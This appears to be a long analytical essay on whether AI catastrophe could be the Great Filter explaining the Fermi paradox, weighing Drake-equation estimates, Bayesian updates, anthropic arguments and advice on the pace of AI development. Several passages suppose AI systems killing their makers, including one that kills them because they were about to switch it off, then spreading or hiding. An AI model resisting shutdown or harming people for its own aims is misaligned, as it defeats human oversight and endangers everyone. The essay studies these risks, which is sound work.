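N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

where L is how many years a civilisation goes on using radio. If L is 100 to 200 years, N is 1 or 2. Large radio telescopes see only a tiny patch of sky at once, so they would almost certainly have missed such rare neighbours.

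The 100 to 200 years is a judgement about how long it takes to get from radio to a disaster with AI, and no data on civilisations stand behind it. (Counting from Marconi's first transmissions in 1895, humanity passed the lower figure in 1995.) Other choices give very different answers:

| Average lifetime | Civilisations in the galaxy now |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 |
| 200 years | 2 |
| 10,000 years | 100 |
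| 1 million years | 10,000 |
| 10 billion years | 100 million |

Researchers use the whole of this range. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, varies lifetimes from 100 years to 10 billion years.

The galaxy could also be empty of other civilisations even if civilisations last a long time. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values for life and intelligence many orders of magnitude below his. If the product of those three factors were one in a billion instead of 0.1, the galaxy would contain about one civilisation even if each lasted 10 billion years.

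A bigger problem with using N is that it counts only the civilisations alive now. That count is relevant to radio signals, but settlers could have come from any civilisation that ever lived. Garrett's values imply a new civilisation every century, or about 100 million over 10 billion years if the rate was steady. Suppose all but one of those lasted 100 years, and the exception lasted 10 billion. The average lifetime would be the 200 years Garrett proposes, yet the exception would have had time to settle the galaxy hundreds of times over. So a short average lifetime can explain why we hear nothing, but the absence of settlers requires that there were no long-lived exceptions.

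### The missing machines

An AI that destroyed its makers would still exist and could spread through space in their place. Someone watching from another star would see an expanding civilisation whether the AI or its makers were the ones spreading.

Machines would be better than their makers at spreading through space, and Hanson's own account of expansion includes self-copying ones. Garrett agrees that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space, since it could withstand long journeys and harsh conditions. He treats the absence of any visible galaxy-scale civilisation as further support for a filter. It does support some filter, but if AI had killed its makers and nothing had stopped the AI, there should be machines everywhere. His argument therefore needs a second disaster that stops the machines.

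The same difficulty arises for Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University, who has also suggested that AI wiped out the aliens. Al-Sibai, in *Filter This*, quotes his warning that it may be unwise to signal our existence to an extraterrestrial AI. That advice makes sense only if some of these AIs still exist after their makers died out, and then it is odd that we have found none.

Olson (2017), a physicist at Boise State University, takes the point furthest in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*. Olson starts from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that most goals give a capable system a reason to acquire resources. Even if every alien species consisted of monks with no interest in worldly gain, a superintelligence that one species designed carelessly might go on taking over galaxies long after the monks were gone. Olson concludes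 that such accidents are potentially among the largest things anyone could observe in the universe.

A civilisation that used most of a galaxy's starlight would give off that energy as heat, which an infrared telescope could detect. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes a search through data from NASA's WISE satellite that found no obvious case. But if a superintelligence set out a billion years ago from a galaxy two billion light years away, no telescope on Earth could have seen it yet. The lack of any sighting is therefore much stronger evidence about our own galaxy and its neighbours than about the universe as a whole.

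De Visscher shows how AI could make the silence harder to explain. He treats creating an interstellar AI as an additional hurdle, as difficult as learning to communicate between stars. But he assumes the AI lasts longer, with a median lifetime of a million years compared with a thousand for its makers, which roughly makes up for the additional hurdle. In his main simulation, the galaxy's leading detectable intelligence is artificial 48% of the time and biological 16% of the time, and there is none in the other 36%. These figures assume that life starts fairly easily. When De Visscher makes its origin much less likely, about 95% of galaxies are empty, and AI hardly affects the result.

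### What their absence is evidence of

If destructive AIs usually spread, the fact that we see none should be evidence about the risk. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, has worked on this kind of inference. *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management* (Miller and Felton, 2017) applies the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence to the lack of any sign of alien civilizations.

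A simple example shows how the absence of visible traces can be evidence against one kind of deadly AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that civilisations are common and a 50% chance that ours is the only one. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that AI usually kills its makers and then spreads where anyone can see it, and that otherwise something else keeps civilisations quiet. This gives four combinations at 25% each. The silence rules out only the one in which civilisations are common and their AIs spread, so the other three rise to a third each. The chance that AI is deadly in this way falls from 50% to 33%, and the chance that we are alone rises from 50% to 67%.

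How much the lack of alien AIs should reassure us about AI depends heavily on how likely we thought aliens were to begin with. Someone who was already 99% sure that we are alone would lower their estimate of the chance of deadly AI only from 50% to 49.7%, because the lack of alien AIs is no comfort if nobody was out there to build one. Proof that civilisations had once been common would completely rule out the deadly kind of AI that spreads, but we would then have to worry about whatever had silenced them.

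Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, calls the Great Filter and unfriendly AI "anti-correlated" for this reason, and supposes that humanity faces at most one of them. He concludes that convincing evidence for both dangers might leave us *more* hopeful than convincing evidence for one. This is less strange than it sounds. A patient whose doctor diagnoses two fatal diseases that can't occur together knows that at least one diagnosis is wrong, and may start to wonder about the doctor. If people who find both arguments convincing are just easily persuaded of doom, they should trust each argument less. (If the two arguments are independent and both strong, however, two fatal diagnoses are still bad news.)

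Miller's assumption that we face at most one of the dangers fails if an AI can destroy its makers and then leave no trace. That might happen in four main ways.

### A war that destroys both

Garrett suggests that competing groups would use AI in weapons before it became superintelligent. Automatic systems could escalate a conflict faster than anyone intended and start a nuclear war. At that stage the AI would still depend on people to run power stations and make chips, so if the war wiped out humanity, the AI would not survive either.

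This explains why no machines came out of the ruins. But it makes AI only a new way to start a nuclear war, and any survivors could rebuild. Even a war that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 800,000 people, and at 1% growth a year they would number eight billion again in under a thousand years. They might well fight more wars, but the sky would stay silent only if, on nearly every inhabited planet, one of those wars eventually killed everyone before anyone left the planet.

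### An AI that cannot leave its planet

Killing everyone may be much easier than running an industrial economy without people. An AI that helped somebody design a plague would not necessarily be able to mine copper, repair a dam or build a chip factory. It might keep running for a few months after everyone died, until its data centre lost power.

Dougan, who thinks falling birth rates are the filter, proposes a gentler version. As populations shrink, machines take over more of the work, but they never become conscious. They remain tools and stop when their makers die out. He infers that machines will not become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe.

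A machine needs to repair itself and find raw materials, and perhaps it could do both without feeling anything, so consciousness seems to be the wrong thing to ask about. The inference also assumes that other civilisations existed to build such machines. If none did, the empty sky is not evidence of what machines can become.

A better version of the argument relies on timing. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that language models suit the human social world but not the physical one, because they don't sense or move anything, and that they are an unlikely route to superintelligence. If he is right, AI could spend years being good enough at biology or computer attacks to cause a catastrophe but unable to keep a factory running.

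No one knows how long those years would last. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, uses "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry" to mean industry beyond the home planet that AI can run, repair and extend with little help. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it. He cites plans such as SpaceX's for up to a million data-centre satellites as early steps, but notes that these are commercial ambitions, not proven engineering. He puts the filter somewhere before a civilisation reaches autonomous AI-cosmoindustry.

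A capable AI with its own plans would have every reason not to attack people until it could survive without them. The disaster therefore has to come from a system that plans badly, or from people who misuse AI. That could easily happen once, but it is hard to see why it would happen to almost every civilisation in the fairly short time before somebody built a more capable AI.

### An AI with no reason to expand

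In May 2026 Sergey Popov argued in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant* that civilisations will hand their largest decisions to AI as they become too complex for anyone else to manage. According to Ivliev's account of the article, a rational AI would see no point in settling the galaxy if the motives are mainly prestige and romance. Such an AI might never have attempted the Moon landings, which the United States carried out six times between 1969 and 1972 and stopped once it had beaten the Soviet Union.

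*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economics. People's wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of their income, so each tenfold increase in income adds about the same amount of wellbeing. If an AI valued stars in this way, going from one star to ten would be worth as much to it as going from ten billion to a hundred billion. Vallstrom also expects AIs to become more cooperative as they grow richer, for the same reasons that cooperation evolved in people.

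Ivliev accepts what Popov says about prestige but thinks an AI would still want backups. A single star system is a single point of failure, and copies elsewhere would protect whatever the AI cared about. His condition for sending them is

pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would finish a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on surviving, and c is the cost of the backups. He argues that c is minute. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or what a one-gigawatt power station generates in half a day. That leaves out losses in the engine and the problem of slowing down, but even a thousand times as much energy would take the power station less than a year and a half. One launch a year for 10,000 years would reach every suitable target within 100 light years.

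The need for backups is a good reason to send some probes, but a much weaker reason to fill a galaxy. If each copy independently has a 90% chance of surviving, two copies bring the chance that at least one survives to 99%, and three bring it to 99.9%. A tenth copy adds almost nothing, which is the kind of diminishing return Vallstrom has in mind. The AI might also fear that distant copies would change and become rivals. Ivliev answers a related worry, that probes would multiply out of control, by supposing that the AI would limit how many copies each probe makes. But such limits would slow or stop the expansion.

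His stronger reply is that what is rational depends on an AI's goals, and different AIs would have different ones. A system that wanted to preserve a library would be satisfied with three backups, but one that wanted to compute as many digits of pi as possible could always use another star. A single such system could fill the galaxy if it arose early enough. Popov and Vallstrom's argument therefore requires nearly every AI to have modest goals, including those that had just killed everyone on their own planet. An AI that killed them to get more resources is unlikely to stop wanting more, and one with no rivals left would face little of the evolutionary pressure to cooperate.

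An AI could kill its makers without wanting to spread to other stars. It might kill them because they were about to switch it off, and then stay near its home star. Ellery points out that stars die, so a species or machine that wants to survive must eventually move. But it could move just once, to a small star that will burn for trillions of years.

### An AI that nobody notices

Perhaps the machines did spread and we have not seen them. Ivliev expects mature expansion to consist of small probes that hibernate for long periods, use little energy and leave living planets alone. Such probes would not heat a galaxy enough for WISE to detect.

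Yet he doesn't think this explains the silence. He estimates that if each probe made only two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. An old civilisation in our part of the galaxy should therefore have left something in the solar system, however quiet its methods. He takes the lack of any clear trace as evidence that no such civilisation existed within reach of us.

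People have barely searched the solar system for signs of probes, though. Ellery argues that it would be difficult to tell an asteroid mined by a probe from one altered by natural processes. He thinks the Moon would have made a better base, and suggests looking there for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which a nuclear reactor built from lunar rock should have left. Until someone carries out searches like this, we can say only that nobody has altered the solar system in an obvious way.

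A quiet AI would also need a motive for staying quiet. One that valued living worlds might leave us alone, but it is unclear why such an AI would have destroyed its makers. One that feared rivals might hide, an idea known as the dark forest hypothesis. But by the logic Ellery describes, frightened civilisations should also destroy any potential competitors they find, and life on Earth has survived even though it has been changing the atmosphere in detectable ways for over two billion years.

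AI that kills its makers could still explain the empty sky if the machines are undetectable or do not spread beyond their home. But if this is true of AIs of all kinds, the sky would look just as empty if every civilisation had built a friendly AI and survived. The silence would then give no reason to think that AI kills its makers.

### How much of the filter AI could supply

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, express the Great Filter as a limit on the product Npq. N is the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, p is the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and q is the chance that this civilisation then becomes visible across the universe. The lack of visible alien civilisations suggests that Npq is not very large. An AI disaster would lower q without affecting N or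 p.

In Hanson's illustration the whole filter is about 10²², or 22 factors of ten. Suppose that biology leaves one civilisation like ours in each large galaxy, which makes 10 billion within view. The table shows what AI would contribute if it stopped a given share of them, meaning that neither the makers nor their machines ever expanded:

| Share that AI stops | Factors of ten | Civilisations still able to expand |
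|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 5 billion |
| 90% | 1 | 1 billion |
| 99% | 2 | 100 million |
| 99.9999% | 6 | 10,000 |
| 99.99999999% | 10 | 1 |

A 90% chance that advanced AI destroys a civilization would account for only one of the 22 factors of ten, a 99% chance for two, and a 99.9% chance for three. The rest has to come from biology or some other danger.

Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the machines always fail too. Let a be the chance that AI destroys its makers and s the chance that the AI then spreads. If every civilisation that survives goes on to expand, the share of cases that end in expansion of one kind or the other is

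(1 − a) + a × s

If AI destroys its makers 99% of the time, and the machines then spread only 10% of the time, the chance that either the makers survive or the machines spread is still 10.9%. AI would therefore contribute slightly less than one factor of ten to the filter. To contribute ten factors of ten, both the makers' chance of survival and the machines' chance of spreading would have to be no more than about one in ten billion.

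Odds like that are hard to believe for creatures that may have little in common. Some might have one government and no rival to race against. A species on a small planet, where rockets need less fuel, might settle neighbouring planets before it built a computer. Others might think so slowly, or be so cautious, that they spent 10,000 years on safety research. Suppose that just 1% of civilisations had some such advantage, and that it gave them an even chance of surviving and expanding. Then at least 0.5% of all civilisations would survive and expand, and AI could account for no more than 2.3 factors of ten, even if the other 99% all failed.

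A recurring danger could eliminate more civilisations than one they face only once. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models the risk that somebody eventually uses advanced biology to wipe everyone out. Half of the remaining civilisations fail in each median survival time, so after 80 such periods only one in 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, is left. AI might work like this if every new generation of systems brought a fresh risk. But civilisations would have to stay on their home planets, exposed to the risk, throughout. If half failed each century, reducing their number by a factor of 10¹⁰ would take about 3,300 years. If Ivliev is right that self-sustaining industry in space is at most 200 years away for a civilisation like ours, at least a quarter would reach it first.

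AI could make nearly every civilisation fail if it posed a problem that no species could avoid. Perhaps aligning a superintelligence is impossible, and every civilisation builds one anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares's view comes closest to this, but the superintelligence they describe kills people as a side effect of pursuing its own aims, and those aims would usually give it a use for other stars. If they are right, AI would be about as dangerous as anything could be, but this would not explain why the sky is empty. The sky might be empty because life hardly ever begins. Even then, the first superintelligence built on a planet where life did begin could kill everyone there.

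## What the Great Filter implies about speed

People who take the Great Filter seriously give opposite advice about speed. Some say that if part of the filter lies ahead, humanity should be more careful with new technology, even if that means less growth. Others say that a civilisation on a single planet will eventually meet a disaster it can't survive, so it should spread out while it can.

### The advice to be careful

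Hanson thinks that the more of the filter remains, the harder people should try to avoid disasters. He would protect the natural world "perhaps even at substantial expense to our economic growth rate" and be especially wary of physics experiments that might destroy the planet. He would also give higher priority to projects like Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, because some people might survive a catastrophe there.

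Hanson's 1998 essay doesn't list AI among the dangers. It mentions machine intelligence as something that could make a civilisation safe from ecological collapse, presumably because machines don't need farmland. Anyone who uses his argument to call for slower AI therefore has to show separately that AI could stop us from expanding into space.

Garrett tries to show this, and concludes that the survival of consciousness may depend on strict global rules for AI. In an article for The Conversation, he estimates that technological civilisations typically last under 100 years. He bases this on the time between 1960, when people became able to signal to other stars, and about 2040, when he expects superintelligence. That would leave 14 years to write the rules and get every country to follow them. Garrett doubts this is possible, because some governments would bend the rules to gain an advantage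 and AI would change faster than regulators could.

### The advice to spread out

Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of hurrying. In May 2021 he wrote that "becoming multiplanetary is one of the greatest filters", according to Science Times (2021). He added that nobody knows how long the chance to reach Mars will last, so "we should act now". That November he wrote that a self-sustaining settlement on Mars would mean "we will have passed one of the greatest filters", also according to Science Times (2021). Fortune (2026) reports that he commissioned a sculpture of the filter in 2022.

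The founders of e/acc give similar advice without mentioning the filter. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they call keeping civilisation in its present state "a recipe for catastrophic failure". They want life and intelligence to preserve themselves by seeking energy beyond the solar system.

Garrett also wants people to settle other planets as soon as possible. He suggests that they could test advanced AI at distant outposts without endangering everyone at once.

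Musk and Garrett argue for developing rockets faster, which is compatible with developing AI more slowly. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. *Маск призвал защитить достижения цивилизации от глобальных катастроф* (Mironov, 2026) reports that he more recently told Tablet magazine that humanity should store its knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, and named loss of control over AI as one of the disasters that might make this necessary.

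If settlers can't manage without AI, the argument for building rockets is also an argument for faster AI. Garrett calls it ironic that AI will probably be a key tool for settling space. SpaceX also puts AI at the centre of its plans in a stock-market filing quoted in Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars*. The article argues that Mars is so hostile, with poisonous soil and air so thin that saliva would boil, that only artificial "posthumans" could live there. If that is right, fast expansion would preserve a civilisation of machines. That might satisfy the founders of e/acc, but not most people who want humanity to survive.

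Suppose instead that people can settle Mars without advanced AI, that it takes 60 years, and that they put off advanced AI until then. With a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, they have about a 6% chance of dying out during the delay. If launching AI today carries a 20% risk of extinction, the delay improves humanity's odds of survival only if it brings that risk below about 15%. Sixty years of safety research might well do so, but then the research would have done more than settling Mars to keep people safe.

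### Why more fear need not change the choice

Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance of no future filter, a 5% chance of one caused by building AI too fast, and a 5% chance of one caused by stagnation, in which civilisations stop advancing, stay on their home planets and eventually die out. Scientists then find fossils on Mars of life that clearly arose independently of life on Earth. Suppose this discovery is ten times as likely if there is a future filter of either kind as if there is none.

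The update multiplies each 5% by ten and then rescales the three numbers to add up to 100%. The results are about 47% for no future filter, 26% for fast AI and 26% for stagnation. The discovery raises the total chance of a future filter from 10% to 53%, which is alarming, but going fast is still as dangerous as going slowly.

If the starting chances are slightly unequal, the discovery magnifies the difference. With 6% for fast AI and 4% for stagnation, the same calculation gives about 32% and 21%, so the safety advantage of going slowly grows from two percentage points to more than ten. Hanson is therefore right that evidence of a large future filter can justify sacrificing more growth, provided people already have reason to think that growth is the greater danger. Someone who started with the figures reversed would have just as strong a reason to speed up.

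The discovery might also affect the two dangers differently. An AI that killed its makers would usually go on to spread, and we see no such AIs, so the fossils would be evidence only for AI disasters in which the AI doesn't spread. Suppose that the 5% for fast AI consists of 4% for AIs that spread and 1% for AIs that don't. Multiplying only the 1% and the 5% for stagnation by ten, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 100%, gives about 9% for fast AI and 32% for stagnation, so the same fossils would then favour speed.

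Miller and Felton draw a similar conclusion in a passage quoted in Turchin and Yampolskiy's *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. They write that the Fermi paradox should make us slightly more willing to try building a self-improving superintelligence, because it might go wrong and expand into the universe. If many civilisations had tried this and failed, we should see the results. Since we don't, perhaps few have tried it, and it might be a way past whatever stopped other civilisations.

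This argument is clever, but it only weakly supports hurrying. Perhaps few civilisations have tried to build a superintelligence because few have ever existed. The argument also concerns *whether* to build a superintelligence rather than how soon, and a civilisation that spent 50 years on safety research first would still have tried.

Stagnation is also a doubtful filter, because nearly every species would have to stop advancing permanently, including any groups that dissented. A starting probability of 5% may therefore be too high for stagnation as well as for AI.

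### What could separate the two dangers

Hanson points out that a radio signal from aliens would probably be bad news, and worse the closer they were, because it would mean that many civilisations reach our stage and almost none get much further. But a signal could also help show what goes wrong.

On Garrett's optimistic figures, about one civilisation in our galaxy would be transmitting at any time if AI destroys each of them after 100 years of using radio. If they stagnate instead and last 10,000 years, about 100 would be transmitting. Detecting one would be roughly 100 times as likely in the second case, so a detection would be evidence that stagnation is the filter. The evidence would be stronger if the message described thousands of years of history on a single planet.

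Hearing nothing only slightly favours the AI explanation. If past searches had a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting any given civilisation, they would miss a single civilisation 99.9% of the time and miss all of 100 civilisations about 90% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the AI explanation only to about 52%.

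Researchers could learn more from traces of dead civilisations if they could date them. A world where industry ended within decades of the first computers would look very different from one where it declined over millennia. Miller and Felton also want astronomers to look for planets that physics experiments have destroyed. But humans probably can't visit other stars until after their own most dangerous period, as Turchin and Yampolskiy note, so the best evidence may come too late to help.

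Evidence from Earth is easier to get. If researchers kept finding dangerous hidden goals in their AI systems and couldn't remove them, that would count against speed. If economies stopped growing and governments lost the ability to cope with pandemics, that would count against delay. Both kinds of evidence bear directly on the danger to humanity, so people can use them without deciding what happened to other civilizations.

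### Reasoning from our own existence

The evidence so far has come from Mars and the sky. Some philosophers think our own existence is also evidence about where the filter lies.

Mark Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, uses a thought experiment from John Leslie and Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes up alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works.

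Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all *possible* observers. This makes a world more likely in proportion to the number of observers in your situation it contains. Before you see your room number, you should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. If you then learn you are in room 7, you should consider heads and tails equally likely, since both worlds contain exactly one person in that room.

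Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from the observers who *actually* exist in some group, called the reference class. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because both worlds contain observers. But a randomly chosen observer is certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and has a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails. If you find yourself in room 7, you should therefore be 99% sure of heads.

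In *SIA doomsday* (March 2010), Katja Grace applied the self-indication assumption (SIA) to the Great Filter. Two possible worlds illustrate the argument. In the first, one civilisation reaches our stage and survives, while in the second, a million reach our stage and all but one later fail. Both worlds might look equally empty to us, but the second contains a million times as many civilisations in our position. If we started out thinking the worlds equally likely, SIA therefore makes the second a million times likelier than the first. Our civilisation's chance of survival then falls from about 50% to about two in a million.

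Even a tiny initial suspicion that much of the filter lies ahead can produce this effect. In a passage that Xu quotes, Grace supposes that you assign a one-in-a-billion chance to half the filter lying ahead, and are otherwise sure that at most one factor of ten does. If the whole filter is 22 factors of ten, as in Hanson's illustration, half of it is 11. Worlds with 11 factors ahead have at least ten billion times as many civilisations at our stage as worlds with one or fewer. Multiplying ten billion by one in a billion gives odds of at least ten to one that half the filter lies ahead.

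The self-sampling assumption (SSA) can give a similar answer for a different reason. Suppose each civilisation has had 100 billion members by the time it reaches our stage, and that a survivor goes on to have 10¹⁶ more. In a world with one civilisation, which survives, only about one observer in 100,000 lives as early as we do. In a world with a million civilisations, about 91% do, because nearly all the civilisations end. If the reference class includes later people, SSA therefore favours the world with a million civilisations by about 90,000 to one. If the class includes only people at our stage, everyone in it lives at our stage in both worlds, so our existence is not evidence for either world. There is no agreed rule for choosing the class.

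In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) develops the argument further by applying both assumptions and a third, which is based on how likely each world is to contain somebody with exactly your experiences and usually agrees with SIA. She finds that all three can raise the estimated risk of extinction, though SSA does so less reliably. She concludes that people should be more worried if they are confident that one of the three is correct. But she also says that at most one of them is, and someone who suspects that all three are wrong can reasonably ignore the result.

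Even if SIA is correct, it doesn't determine how fast we should build AI. The person in the earlier example gave 90% to no future filter and 5% each to fast AI and stagnation. If each future filter implies a million times as many civilisations at our stage, SIA lowers the first probability to below 0.001% and raises the other two to almost exactly 50% each.

### Objections to the doomsday argument

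Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times as likely to be true. Similarly, if chemists found strong evidence that life almost never begins, a believer in SIA might have to tell them they were probably wrong.

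That is hard to accept, but SSA has awkward results too. Under SSA, the person in room 7 should be 99% sure how a fair coin landed, even though someone would have been in that room either way.

A world can also contain many civilisations like ours that don't die out. If something had prevented them all from starting until recently, none would have had time to reach us. SIA would favour such a world, and everyone in it might survive. But it is hard to explain what held them back, since planets like Earth began forming billions of years before Earth did.

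Slow travel could also leave room for many civilisations without requiring any of them to die out. In an example that Xu takes from Olson and Ord, you hear two equally convincing lectures. One implies that civilisations can spread at no more than about a tenth of the speed of light, and the other implies about nine-tenths. Slower expansion would leave room for roughly 1,000 times as many civilisations to have reached our stage by now, so SIA implies that you should be 99.9% sure of the slower speed.

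Other attempts to refute the argument have failed. In *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*, a former supporter raised an objection, then withdrew it after deciding that the argument works.

Xu's own objection, based on interviews with Carl Shulman, assumes SIA and applies it to simulated people too. A civilisation that spread through space might have enough computers to simulate enormous numbers of people who think they are living at our stage. Xu supposes that it would create a trillion times as many such people as the doomed civilisations contain. SIA would then favour the world with the successful civilisation by a trillion to one, and we would probably be in one of its simulations.

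Perhaps such simulations are impossible, or the people in them would not be conscious. But even if the chance that conscious simulations are possible were only one in a million, SIA would still favour the simulations by a million to one. This seems a serious problem for anyone who uses SIA to predict doom, because it is hard to justify accepting the first enormous shift and rejecting the second. Neither Xu nor Shulman endorses SIA. They argue only that it doesn't have the implication Grace thought it did.

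### Plans that everyone would think of

Suppose, despite these objections, that there is a powerful filter ahead. Shulman (2012), in *Future filter fatalism*, compares the situation to a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death says he will come for the man tomorrow, so the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day.

Shulman argues that an obvious plan can't save us, because the civilisations that failed will have tried it too. Suppose that only one civilisation in a million gets through the filter, and that 10% of them carry out some plan. Even if every survivor carried it out, the plan worked for only one in 100,000 of the civilisations that used it. A plan can offer an even chance of survival only if no more than one civilisation in 500,000 carries it out.

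If caution or rapid expansion were enough to get a civilization past the Great Filter, we would probably see signs of other civilizations, because both ideas are easy to think of. Any species that can imagine a dangerous machine can presumably imagine building it slowly, and any species with rockets would surely notice that living on two planets is safer than living on one.

But a civilisation may have an idea and fail to carry it out. Perhaps nearly every civilisation wants to be careful, then races because it doesn't trust its rivals. If so, few are actually careful, and caution could still work. Similarly, many species might plan to settle other planets but run out of time. Shulman's argument therefore counts heavily against good intentions, but less against achievements that few civilisations have managed. Musk's settlement on Mars would be reassuring only if most civilisations never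 get that far.

A weaker filter also leaves more room for hope. If one civilisation in 100 gets through, and only 2% develop AI carefully, careful development could still give that 2% an even chance of getting through.

Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest making some important choices at random, such as which technologies to develop and which to abandon. If 100 civilisations have failed before us, we could make about seven of these choices by tossing a coin. Seven tosses have 128 possible results, so if only one of them is safe, our chance of survival is a little under 1%. That is poor, but better than repeating what killed everyone else. They add that if every civilisation acted randomly, the randomness might be what kills them, so they would first toss a coin to decide whether to use the random method at all.

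Turchin and Yampolskiy admit that the coin-toss plan makes sense only for someone who is sure the filter lies ahead. If it doesn't, giving up vaccines because of a coin toss would cause needless deaths. They also warn that refusing to build AI might itself be the common mistake, if AI is the only thing that could control dangers such as engineered viruses. That possibility is a reason to compare the dangers of both choices instead of tossing a coin.

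Miller and Felton's more practical suggestion is to look for knowledge that earlier civilisations could not have had. Astronomers discovered dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, by studying distant exploding stars. If it would have been undetectable a billion years ago, it might offer a clue that earlier civilisations lacked. It is hard to see how dark energy would help anyone survive AI, but more astronomy is unlikely to do much harm.

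People have to choose how fast to develop AI without knowing where the filter is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no large filter lies ahead, in which case careful development would cut the risk from AI from 20% to 10%. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a filter so strong that even a careful civilisation has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of surviving. Being careful then raises humanity's overall chance of survival by about nine percentage points, and almost all of that gain comes from the worlds without the strong filter. Reversing the 90% and the 10% reduces the gain to about one point, but it still comes almost entirely from those worlds. How much care is worth taking in them depends on how dangerous AI is and how quickly research can make it safer, and the lack of any sign of alien civilisations provides little evidence about either.
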